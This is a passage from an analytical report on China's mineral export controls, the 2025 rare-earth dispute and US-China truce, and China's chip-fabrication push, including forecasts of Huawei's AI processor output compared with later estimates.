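Higher prices account for only 6.1% of the gallium loss, or about $190 million. The rest comes from products that factories cannot make for lack of gallium. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on whether American consumption falls.

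### Prices and Chinese exports

Prices rose well above the USGS model's central case. Wachtmeister compares European spot prices before the July 2023 announcement with their later peaks and finds that gallium rose by 365% and germanium by 400%. Antimony, which the USGS did not model, peaked at 437% above its January 2023 price. *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* (Hart and Funaiole, 2026) reports a record gallium price of $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, five months after China suspended the ban.

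Stockpiling probably explains part of the difference. The USGS assumed that holders would release their stocks in a shortage, but many buyers rushed to build up stocks instead. The controls may not account for the whole increase in germanium's price, since much of it came a year after licensing began, when the price was also rising inside China. The controls' effect on gallium is clearer because its price stayed far lower in China than in Europe.

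Exports also fell sharply. China exported 36,656 kilograms of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2023 and only 7,520 in the same months of 2025, according to the USGS data sheet *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026). Its exports of raw gallium were 94% lower in 2025 than in 2024. For raw gallium, at least, a measure that formally banned sales to one country had come close to the worldwide halt in the USGS scenario.

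### American imports and consumption

Schnebele and Tolcin give the official American figures, in kilograms. Those for 2025 are estimates.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal imports | 11,400 | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| Gallium arsenide wafer imports (total weight) | 424,000 | 163,000 | 152,000 | 110,000 |
| Reported gallium consumption | 19,700 | 17,800 | 18,700 | 19,000 |
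| Germanium metal imports | 14,000 | 22,000 | 21,000 | 7,000 |
| Germanium dioxide imports | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 17,000 |

Takshashila used such figures in its study to judge whether China's controls had worked. It looked at American consumption, prices, and whether buyers found other suppliers or materials. It would count lower consumption as a success for China if buyers had failed to find substitutes, and higher prices as a success unless they also brought new suppliers into the market.

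The restrictions pushed up prices, with international retail prices of high-purity grades rising by more than 200%, but American industrial consumption did not fall. Takshashila attributes this to new suppliers, more wafer production in the United States and, for germanium, recycling. It concludes that China failed to gain lasting leverage.

Gallium consumption figures support this conclusion. Use in 2025 was about 4% below its 2022 level and slightly higher than in 2024, whereas the USGS model projected a fall of about 40% in a complete cut-off. American buyers also paid much less than spot prices suggest. The average value of imported gallium metal rose 34%, from $432 per kilogram in 2022 to $580 in 2025.

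The consumption figures, however, cover only gallium that American industry uses directly and leave out most of what arrives inside finished goods. CSIS thinks the true total, including imported wafers, magnets and LEDs, could be up to 200 tonnes a year, about ten times the reported amount. Imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell by 74% between 2022 and 2025. China's controls are unlikely to be the main cause, since China supplied less than 5% of these wafers before them and most of the fall came in 2023. Still, steady consumption of the metal does not prove that American users got all the gallium products they wanted.

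The conclusion about germanium is much less certain, because the USGS has published no consumption figure since 2021. Takshashila infers from imports, exports, recycling and the likely use of stocks that consumption held up. Yet combined US imports of metal and dioxide fell from 32 tonnes in 2024 to 24 tonnes in 2025. Net imports were about 17 tonnes, compared with 22 in 2022. Companies that stocked up in 2023 and 2024 could have covered the difference, but they could not do so every year.

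### How the metal still reached American buyers

Some of the restricted material reached the United States through third countries, and the evidence is clearest for antimony. *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China’s export ban* (2025), a Reuters investigation carried by BNN Bloomberg, found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, more than in almost the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony, and each has a single smelter. The Thai subsidiary of a Chinese producer shipped about 27 times as much to the United States between December and May as it had a year earlier.

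Gallium is easier to hide. The head of Gallant Metals, an American company, told Reuters that he obtained about 200 kilograms a month from China in packages labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. That would be 2.4 tonnes a year, about an eighth of reported American consumption. He wanted 500 kilograms a month but feared that larger shipments would attract attention. China began a campaign against such trade in May 2025, and serious offenders can go to prison for more than five years.

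Hart and Funaiole doubt that rerouting explains most of the gallium still reaching the United States. Chinese customs data show very little raw gallium leaving for any country, although gallium mislabelled as zinc would not be counted. Hart and Funaiole note that American imports in 2025 came mainly from places such as Germany, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, which recover gallium from chip production waste. Most of that gallium originally came from China. Recycling can therefore keep American factories supplied for a while, but there will be less waste to recycle if too little new gallium reaches chipmakers.

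By early 2026, Neo Performance Materials, the main North American supplier, said that a shortage of scrap was holding back its growth. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, reported that it had received no permits to export them to the United States. The suspension had lifted the ban, but the licensing office could still refuse or delay permits.

### Forecasting errors in both directions

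Forecasters who left counter-controls out in October 2022 missed a measure that China announced within nine months. Gallium would have been hard to name in advance, but it was possible to narrow down the candidates. In February 2024 the consultancy Trivium ranked minerals by their importance to China's rivals, China's hold on the supply and the likely harm to Chinese industry. Of the twelve that Wachtmeister reproduces, China had restricted three by then, and it restricted five more by the end of 2025. It had also restricted tellurium and molybdenum, which were not among the twelve. A forecaster could have made a similar list in 2022, though without the evidence from 2023 that China was willing to act.

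Other forecasters expected too much damage because they assumed the target's behaviour would not change. CSIS warned in 2025 that the shortage might soon affect key production lines and leave companies facing "dire challenges". The USGS allowed for stocks, lower use and new production, but it assumed that US supply would fall by the same proportion as everyone else's. Instead, American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in the year that China's raw exports almost stopped. The United States reports using about 19 tonnes a year in a world market of several hundred, and a buyer that small can often find what it needs by paying more.

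The Carnegie Endowment made the closest forecast, predicting in February 2025 that the ban would at most cause price spikes for American industry, and that rerouting and inefficiency were more likely than widespread disruption. Nath and Bean also expected a manageable effect. Both forecasts accounted for ways around a ban as well as China's market share.

These successes deserve less weight when the concern is military production, because a small shortage could stop an important product with little effect on GDP or total consumption. Hart and Funaiole cite an estimate that one battery of the THAAD missile defence system needs about 77 kilograms of gallium. Even at the record price of April 2026, that amount would cost only about $142,000, so the Pentagon's risk is being unable to get enough gallium rather than having to pay more for it.

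China's leverage may weaken over time. Takshashila argues that it rests on low prices rather than on a skill that others lack, so persistently high prices should bring in competitors. CSIS is less confident, because China could flood the market again and ruin them, and because it controls the best extraction resin. Several countries are planning plants, but Hart and Funaiole do not expect the projects that the US government is funding to reach full capacity before mid-2027.

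## China's rare-earth restrictions and the trade truce of 2025

Rare earths gave China much more leverage than gallium or germanium had. Within two months of its first restrictions in April 2025, some carmakers had to stop production because they lacked magnets. By November, the United States had withdrawn or suspended several of its own export controls to keep supplies moving. However, China first imposed the restrictions in response to tariffs, so they are less direct evidence of how it responds to chip controls.

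### Rare earths, separation and magnets

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements that are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust but seldom concentrated enough to mine at a profit. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), permanent magnets account for about 95% of the value of rare earths consumed worldwide. The strongest magnets in common use contain neodymium and praseodymium. Manufacturers often add dysprosium or terbium, two "heavy" rare earths, so that the magnets keep their strength when hot. Electric cars, wind turbines, industrial motors and missiles all use these magnets.

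A mine crushes the ore and concentrates the minerals. A refinery then separates the mixed rare earths into individual oxides, which other plants turn into metals, alloys and finally magnets. Separation is the hardest step because the elements are chemically so similar. Each pass of the chemical process separates them only slightly, so the refinery has to repeat it many times. If each pass doubled the ratio of dysprosium to a neighbouring element, ten passes would take an even mixture to a ratio of about a thousand to one.

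In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% and made 94% of the magnets. Refining is a tighter chokepoint than mining because a new mine elsewhere does not help a manufacturer if the ore still has to go to China for refining.

Refineries are also hard to replicate. The IEA reports that few companies outside China sell the equipment, that delivery can take several years, and that Western firms lack some of the data needed to design a separation process. Refiners usually have to sell large amounts of cheap cerium and lanthanum along with the valuable elements, and many ores contain radioactive thorium and uranium. For critical minerals in general, the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* estimates that a refinery outside the dominant country costs 20% to more than 150% more to build than one inside it, and about 50% more on average to run.

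### From April to June 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced unusually high tariffs. China responded by requiring export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement covered their compounds and magnets containing them, and applied to exports to every country.

Exporters could still ship once they had a licence, but sales fell sharply in April and May. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere struggled to find magnets, and some cut production or closed plants temporarily. China also tried to control what its customers did with the material. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites local press reports that Chinese officials wrote to manufacturers in South Korea, telling them not to send equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the US military or its contractors.

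Talks in Geneva in May seemed to have calmed the dispute. Then the US Commerce Department issued guidance warning companies about using Ascend chips, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's AI processors. CSIS writes that China stopped rare-earth exports entirely in mid-May, after this guidance. A causal link is plausible but uncertain. Geopolitechs describes the same sequence as based on unverified media reports. Exports were also falling before the guidance, so slow licensing may explain part of the drop in May.

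Washington answered with restrictions on chip design software and on ethane, a raw material for plastics. It also suspended existing licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. CSIS regards both sides' measures as negotiating leverage with little connection to national security.

In a June settlement, China agreed to issue rare-earth licences, and the United States agreed to lift its new restrictions and allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H20. According to CSIS, Washington also committed, at least implicitly, to issuing no new export controls on China. Rare-earth exports recovered over the following months, but magnets made outside China still sold at a significant premium.

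### The October rules

The settlement lasted about three months. In September BIS added more than 30 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, and on 29 September it announced the Affiliates Rule, which extended the controls to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies on the list. About an hour later, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) condemned the rule and promised to take "necessary measures". Chinese officials had apparently expected restraint. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had reportedly said after talks in Madrid two weeks earlier that Washington would impose no new technology restrictions.

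On 9 October, the first working day after a national holiday, China announced a package of measures. Geopolitechs goes through them one by one:

- Exporters would need licences for five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), and for more than 20 types of equipment and components used to mine, separate and process rare earths.
- Chinese citizens and companies would need a licence to help foreigners mine or refine rare earths or make magnets. This resembles the American limit on "U.S. persons" who work for advanced Chinese fabs.
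- Licensing would also cover some lithium batteries, battery materials and synthetic diamond products.
- China barred 14 foreign organisations from trading with it. One was TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see who made them. It had found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix in one of Huawei's Ascend processors.

The most far-reaching measure applied to goods made outside China. Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a company in Germany, say, could need a Chinese licence to sell a component to a customer in the United States. The rule covered certain magnets, parts containing them, and "targets", the blocks of material from which chipmakers deposit thin coatings. If *v* is the value of the listed Chinese rare earths in an item and *V* the value of the whole item, the company needed a licence when

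v / V ≥ 0.001.

Two dollars' worth of Chinese dysprosium in a $2,000 motor assembly would have been enough to trigger the restrictions. A separate test covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology. Each seller would also have had to declare the Chinese content to the next buyer, passing the obligation down the supply chain.

MOFCOM would normally refuse licences for foreign military users and for organisations on its control lists, together with their subsidiaries owned 50% or more. It would decide case by case on three uses that bear directly on AI:

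- research on, or production of, processors at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with at least 256 layers
- equipment and materials for making or testing such chips
- AI research with potential military uses

Nvidia's AI processors are made on processes well below the 14-nanometre threshold, so the rule would have given MOFCOM some control over some supplies to the fabs that make them. Geopolitechs notes that the rule's wording closely follows the American chip controls and that its treatment of subsidiaries resembles the Affiliates Rule. An anonymous source cited by the newsletter said ASML was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments.

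China suspended the provisions on foreign-made goods in November, before they were due to take effect on 1 December, so nobody knows whether it could have enforced them. In February 2025 the Carnegie Endowment had judged that MOFCOM probably lacked the practical ability to enforce export controls in third countries.

### AI hardware and the industries under pressure

AI hardware probably uses only a small part of the world's rare earths. The IEA names AI data centres among the users of permanent magnets but gives no tonnage for them. Chip factories also use rare earths in small quantities, but cannot easily do without them. Lithography machines contain magnets strengthened with dysprosium, as do ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer. Yttrium compounds line the chambers of etching machines and protect them from corrosive gas.

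The pressure on Washington came mostly through other industries, above all the car industry. The IEA estimates that the October rules, fully applied, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $3 trillion in cars. Cars, other transport and electronics together make up almost 85% of the total, according to NAM's *Study*, a summary of the IEA's figures by an American manufacturers' association. That leaves about $1 trillion for all other users combined, including defence and data centres.

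The $6.5 trillion is the value of production that depends on rare earths, and the actual loss would probably be much smaller. The USGS estimate of $3.4 billion for a gallium and germanium cut-off measures the loss in American GDP after companies have used their stocks and adjusted, so the two figures are not comparable.

Plants stopped because they could not get magnets at all. As with gallium, higher prices alone would have done little harm. The IEA calculates that tripling the price of rare earths (a 200% rise) would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car. This implies a cost share, θ, of 0.05%, or about $15 in a car that costs $30,000 to make.

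This made China's leverage easy to overlook in a study of AI chips. A forecaster who searched the chip supply chain for materials that China could withhold would have found gallium, and perhaps yttrium, but the shortage that led the United States to negotiate was in car factories.

### The terms of the truce

Trump and Xi reached a wider agreement in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) sets out what each side promised. These are the main terms:

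| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspend the October measures; issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers | Suspend the Affiliates Rule for one year |
| Tariffs | Suspend retaliatory tariffs announced since 4 March 2025 | Remove 10 percentage points from the tariffs imposed over fentanyl; keep the higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended |
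| Other measures | End investigations of American chip companies; buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028 | Suspend measures against Chinese shipping for one year |

The Affiliates Rule was the only American export control on the list. The restrictions on design software had ended in the summer, and the main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment stayed in force.

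The White House exaggerated when it claimed that the general licences amounted to the "de facto removal" of every control China had imposed since 2023. JD Supra's *China Suspends Export Controls on Certain Critical Minerals and Related Items*, a legal briefing, notes that China announced no change to the April licensing of seven rare earths and kept its ban on dual-use exports to American military users. Pillsbury, a law firm, also found that several rare-earth restrictions remained. A general licence makes trade easier for the buyers it covers, but China can still tighten supplies through the licensing system. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), a newsletter article, the April requirements were still in force at the start of December 2026.

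China formally suspended the October rules on 7 November 2025, until 10 November 2026 (Bloomberg, *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce*, 2025). On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule the same day. Both suspensions now end on 10 January 2027, which suggests that each government is keeping its measure in reserve in case the other revives its own.

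### Changes in American policy

China's restrictions helped to change the US policy of technology denial. The US lifted its software restriction, which it had imposed only a few weeks earlier to put pressure on China. Allowing sales of the H20 was a larger concession, because it raised the performance of the best chip that China could legally buy. Rare earths may not have been the only reason for it, however, since Nvidia wanted those sales and the US government took a share of the proceeds.

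Suspending the Affiliates Rule let companies on the Entity List buy through subsidiaries that were not on it. The truce also discouraged new controls. CSIS (2026) found that since the Busan talks, Washington had effectively paused all export control actions that might affect China. That pause had ended by 15 November 2026, when BIS (2026) announced its rule on remote access to advanced chips.

Invented figures can show how much these second-round responses matter to a forecast. Suppose that China would have 100 units of compute in 2027 if American controls stayed as they were, and 130 if Washington loosened them. If Chinese retaliation created a 40% chance of loosening, the expected amount would be

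0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 130 = 112.

A forecaster who predicted every Chinese measure but assumed American policy would not change would still have forecast 100. The gap could be larger, because an unchanged policy was not the most likely course before the retaliation. Washington had tightened its chip controls in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and might have continued to.

Forecasters had some reason to assume that the United States would not bargain over these controls. CSIS writes that Washington had traditionally changed export controls only when the security risk changed, and had never bargained with them. The case of ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, was an important exception. The United States cut ZTE off from American chips in 2018, and within months the company was close to bankruptcy. President Trump then intervened at Xi's personal request, as Gregory Allen recounted in his 2023 paper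 for CSIS. Forecasters in 2022 knew that Trump had relaxed a technology restriction after an appeal from Beijing, and that he might return to office.

U.S. concessions may also have a slower effect through allies. CSIS argues that the Netherlands, Japan and others have less reason to adopt costly controls if they think Washington may trade away its own. Because the denial policy depends on these countries' equipment makers, a concession on one rule could weaken others that were not negotiated.

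BIS began considering sales of the more powerful H200 in January 2026, two months after the truce, but the timing alone does not show that the truce or the rare-earth restrictions were the cause.

### Tariffs or chip controls as the cause

A reasonable objection to this comparison is that China was fighting a trade war. For two and a half years after October 2022, it did not use its strongest mineral leverage against the chip controls, though it banned exports of some rare-earth processing technology in December 2023. It began requiring export licenses for the seven elements only after the April 2025 tariffs. Those very high tariffs may also have given China less to lose by retaliating, since they already threatened much of its trade with the United States.

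The later steps fit this explanation less well. If CSIS is right about May, China cut off supplies in response to guidance about AI chips while the tariff dispute was easing. The October package came ten days after a new export control, the Affiliates Rule, which former *Global Times* editor Hu Xijin blamed for that round of tension. The case-by-case review of advanced chips and the listing of TechInsights also suggest that Chinese officials had the technology dispute in mind.

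The Affiliates Rule was one of several American provocations that autumn. The United States also announced port fees on Chinese ships, sanctioned Chinese buyers of Iranian oil and proposed to stop Chinese airlines from flying over Russia on the way to America. China had probably prepared its package before the rule appeared, because the ten days between the two included a national holiday and left very little time to draft so many detailed notices. China's legal basis for controlling foreign-made goods dated from October 2024. The American rule could still have determined when China acted, and perhaps whether it did.

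A reasonable reading is that tariffs led China to set up the licensing system, and that new technology restrictions were then enough to make it use or expand the system. The events of 2025 are therefore useful evidence about chip controls imposed during a wider trade conflict, but weak evidence about chip controls alone. The gallium ban of December 2024 is a better guide to China's response to chip controls alone, and it exerted much less pressure. The truce is equally hard to interpret. It covered tariffs, soybeans, fentanyl and shipping as well as technology, so nobody can say what Washington would have conceded for rare earths alone.

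### Carnegie's forecast of February 2025

Two months before the first restrictions, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the United States should expect further Chinese curbs, "likely including graphite, rare earths, and strategic metals". It called graphite a logical next step and treated rare-earth magnets as the most serious danger. It warned that no supply chain outside China could make up the shortfall if China cut off magnets.

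Its remarks on timing were even better. It said countermeasures "would be guaranteed" if Trump escalated another tariff war while tightening the chip controls further. Trump imposed the tariffs in April, and China retaliated immediately. Because the forecast named a trigger, it was more useful than a general warning that China might one day restrict rare earths.

Carnegie wrote its forecast after the December 2024 ban and another set of mineral restrictions in February 2025, so it had much more evidence than forecasters had in 2022. It was right about the material and the trigger but still gave little indication of how American policy would change. It paid more attention to industrial damage and new sources of supply than to whether Washington might make concessions on chips.

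### Allen's forecast and the growth of other suppliers

In May 2023 Allen predicted that a rare-earth cut-off would set off a rush to build mines and refineries, as China's restrictions on Japan had in 2010, and that a crisis could greatly shorten the usual delays. He argued that China lacked both chip technology and a credible way to get it, whereas the United States and its allies were vulnerable in rare earths only because they had not shown enough political will.

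He was right about the rush. Advanced economies committed about $65 billion of public money to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, although the IEA cautions that they have paid out much less. The Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only American rare-earth mine. It also guaranteed the company at least $110 per kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium products for ten years, according to *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a review by BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland. In June 2026 the G7 countries agreed that by 2030 no single country outside the group should control more than 60% of the supply of rare earths and permanent magnets.

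Output has also grown in the United States and Malaysia, reducing China's share of refining for the four main magnet elements from 91% in 2024 to 84% in 2025. The restrictions can explain little of this growth, since most plants that produced in 2025 must have been under construction before April. MP Materials (2026) reported producing a record 917 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium in the first quarter of 2026, 63% more than a year earlier. The price guarantee provided $42.3 million of the $132.9 million the company took in that quarter, so the expansion still depends heavily on government support.

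Heavy rare earths and finished magnets are further behind. Bloomberg's *Pentagon-Backed MP Materials to Start Rare Earths Plant in 2026* (2025) reported that the company planned a plant to make about 200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium a year. A year later, MP was still preparing to produce two heavy rare earths commercially. According to Griffin's *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026), it expected to ship its first qualified magnets to General Motors in the last quarter of 2026. Meanwhile, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China.

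The IEA has compared capacity outside China with the demand it expects outside China in 2035. It counts existing facilities and their planned expansions, but not entirely new projects.

| Stage | Share of 2035 demand covered | Further growth needed to cover it all |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | About 50% | 2 times |
| Refining | About 25% | 4 times |
| Magnets | Well below 20% | 6 times |

New mines are the easier part of the problem. Even if companies build every project they have announced, magnet production outside China in 2035 will be only about a third of mining capacity outside China. The IEA estimates that about $60 billion of investment is needed over the next decade.

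The West lacked political will, but its producers also lack skilled workers and specialised equipment. Only one company outside China sells the machinery for an important process that improves a magnet's performance, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. China's ban on exporting processing technology makes such gaps harder to close. But they are smaller than China's gap in EUV lithography, so Allen's contrast between the two sides was sound.

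He was more right on one point than the slow growth of refining suggests. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of imports of the main magnet materials and magnets would have a net operating cost of only about $200 million for all countries outside China. Such a stockpile requires no new technology, and it might have kept carmakers working through April and May 2025.

His comparison with 2010 was less reassuring than he thought. Japan responded to that episode by cutting its total demand for rare earths by 30%, but China's share of the world's sintered magnet production still rose from about half in 2005 to 94% by 2024. Interest in other suppliers faded once Chinese material was cheap and available again. Price guarantees are meant to keep that from happening again, but they will have to last for years.

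Timing matters most for a forecast of the chip controls. China reduced supplies within weeks, and the United States agreed to concessions about two months later. New refineries and magnet plants could not have affected those negotiations. They may weaken China's position in the 2030s, but MP Materials had yet to begin regular magnet deliveries to General Motors when the two governments extended their truce in November 2026. China had added the company to its export control list that June.

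## China's investment in its own chip fabrication

Mineral restrictions gave China bargaining power but did not supply it with AI chips. For those it relies on domestic production, which the state has funded since 2014. By 2023 a Chinese factory could make a phone chip that the US government had tried to stop it from making. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI processors in 2026, which together will have less than 4% of the computing power that Nvidia will ship that year. Analysts disagree about how much of the Chinese effort is a reaction to American controls. Forecasters need to know this because whatever China would have done without the controls belongs in *r₀*, the no-change case.

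### The ZTE case

The telecommunications company ZTE sold Iran products containing American chips, in breach of US sanctions. It pleaded guilty in March 2017 and paid a $1.2 billion fine. American officials then caught it breaking the terms of the settlement, and in April 2018 they barred it from buying US-designed chips. Many international telecommunications standards specify American chips, so ZTE had no alternative supplier, and its factories stopped until President Trump intervened.

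CSIS treats this as the moment when Chinese leaders began to think of chips mainly as a matter of national security. In July 2018 the newspaper of China's science ministry ran a series on 35 technologies for which China depended on other countries, seven of them in semiconductors. That November a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the legislature's standing committee that China should learn from the ban and avoid "repeating this disaster".

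The United States then restricted Huawei's purchases in May 2019, and by August 2020 had cut the company off from nearly all chips made with American technology. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019, but in early 2023 it hoped to sell only 30 million that year. By October 2022, the company had been under American controls for more than three years and had strong reason to look for a Chinese manufacturer.

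### State funds and early purchases

China invests in chip companies mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Fund, known as the Big Fund. The amounts for the first two rounds and the local funds come from CSIS. The figure for the third round comes from a September 2023 Reuters report, when Beijing was still preparing the round.

| Programme | Start | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, first round | 2014 | $21 billion |
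| Big Fund, second round | 2019 | $35 billion |
| 15 local government funds | Various | $25 billion |
| Big Fund, third round | 2024 | About $40 billion (planned) |

China also supports its chip industry with grants, tax breaks and cheap loans. A State Council directive of July 2020 exempted some chip companies from profit tax for up to ten years and told local governments to do everything in their power to help the industry. *Tech War or Phony War?* (Fuller 2023) reports that the first round of the Big Fund went mostly to factories, while the second also gave substantial sums to companies that make chipmaking equipment.

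Much of the money was wasted. In the first eight months of 2022, 3,470 Chinese chip companies closed, and the authorities arrested several leaders of the Big Fund on corruption charges that year. An American official told CSIS that the subsidies already exceeded what the industry could "productively absorb".

After the October 2022 controls, Beijing reportedly considered a further package of more than a trillion yuan ($143 billion), then paused it in January 2023. Fuller suspects the pause may have been a feint, since China had become more secretive about industrial policy. The Big Fund's three rounds began at five-year intervals, with the third starting in May 2024. The third round's timing therefore looks routine, though its size may partly be a reaction to the controls.

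Chinese companies also bought foreign equipment and parts before new rules could stop them. Equipment makers called this "non-market demand" because the buyers were ordering far more than they needed at the time. China imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from Japan and the Netherlands, whose controls were about to take effect.

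*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in memory. Washington announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Between those dates alone, Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China, and Chinese buyers accumulated about 13 million in all. Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC in Taiwan, in violation of the controls. A new restriction is therefore likely to increase imports before it takes effect and cause a shortage a year or two later.

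### The phone chip of August 2023

On 29 August 2023, while US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had made its main processor on a 7-nanometre process. (The term "7-nanometre" refers to a generation of technology and no longer corresponds to any one measurement on the chip.) The US government had been trying since 2020 to keep SMIC from making chips more advanced than 10 nanometres. In October 2022 it went further and tried to push Chinese chipmaking back to generations older than 14 nanometres.

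SMIC had no extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. It used an older type, deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, whose limits follow from a formula for the finest detail a lens can print:

R = k₁ · λ / NA.

Here λ is the light's wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k₁ is a process factor that chipmakers lower to print finer features. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and have an NA of 1.35. With k₁ at about 0.27, *R* is 38 nanometres, which is too coarse for the densest parts of a 7-nanometre chip. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

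Chipmakers get around the limit by multi-patterning. They split a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and print them in turn, with the lines of each falling between those of the others. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error. Each must also line up almost perfectly with the one before, so the Dutch and American rules of 2023 define restricted DUV machines partly by how accurately they align successive exposures.

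SMIC's work on 7-nanometre chips predated the controls, and TSMC had mass-produced such chips without EUV by 2018. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* explains that SMIC was already selling 14-nanometre chips in 2019 and that a factory can reuse most of its equipment for the next generation, sometimes more than 90% of it. SMIC began work on the process behind the phone chip by early 2020. By July 2022 at the latest, three months before the controls, it was selling simpler 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining.

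The phone also relied heavily on foreign technology. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese companies could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment that a 7-nanometre factory needs. Huawei had probably designed the processor with pirated American software, and the phone's memory came from SK Hynix in South Korea, which said it had stopped dealing with Huawei.

### Why AI chips are harder to make

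A factory's costs depend on how many wafers it processes, so its yield, the share of chips that work, largely determines what each good chip costs. SMIC's yield in 2023 was about 50%, according to CSIS's sources. TSMC had reached 76% in its early 7-nanometre production in 2017. If defects are scattered at random with an average density *D*, the chance that a die of area *A* escapes them is roughly

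Y = e^(−D·A).

Manufacturing defects ruin a larger share of large dies than of small ones. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone processor work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would work. Fewer large dies also fit on a wafer, so a wafer of phone chips would yield about 30 times as many working chips as a wafer of AI dies.

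Huawei seems to have switched to smaller dies to get around low yields. Its best AI processor of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The Ascend 950, which followed in 2026, uses two of about 400. With the defect density in Epoch AI's example, this change would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%.

Poor yield makes AI chips expensive, but it does not explain why China makes so few. CSIS calculated in 2023 that SMIC could produce perhaps ten million AI chips a year, even at low yields, if it gave them all of a planned 35,000 wafers a month. The tighter limit is memory. A phone can use ordinary memory, whereas a leading AI processor needs HBM. A 910C takes two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, so before losses in assembly the number of finished chips is

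N = min(dies / 2, stacks / 8).

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of an older model, but there was too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to turn them all into finished processors. Two million HBM stacks are enough for 250,000 chips.

### Forecasts of Huawei's output

American officials' statements about China's capacity were easy to misread. Three weeks after the phone appeared, Raimondo told a House committee that "we don't have any evidence" that China could make 7-nanometre chips "at scale" (Toh, *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones*). She did not say that China lacked the ability, and she did not define "at scale". CSIS's figures for that year imply that SMIC could make about 38 million phone processors annually, if a third of its 35,000 advanced wafers a month went to 7-nanometre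 chips and half of the chips worked. That would be enough for many phones, but it is small compared with TSMC's output.

In April 2024 Raimondo said the Huawei chip was "years behind what we have" (Hawkins and Diaz, 2024). Her assessment has held up well, as Fortune (2026) still put SMIC and Huawei about five years behind TSMC in May 2026.

The official forecast for 2025 looks less accurate. On 12 June that year Jeffrey Kessler, the commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told Congress that Huawei's Ascend production capacity would be "at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He also warned against "a false sense of security", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascends in 2025, four times Kessler's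 upper limit.

Definitions may explain part of the gap. Many of those chips contained TSMC dies and Korean memory, so Kessler may have been closer to the truth if he meant what China could make unaided. People who used the number had no way of knowing whether he did.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made a longer forecast in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, after the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200. In his deliberately generous case, Huawei would produce 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, with about 5%, 4% and 2% of Nvidia's aggregate computing power. His median case has half as many chips, and shares of under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

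The table sets these forecasts beside Epoch AI's estimates from September 2026.

| Forecast | Year | Ascend chips forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | 800,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| McGuire, high case | 2025 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM | 1.5 million |
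| McGuire, median case | 2026 | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million | 1.5 million |

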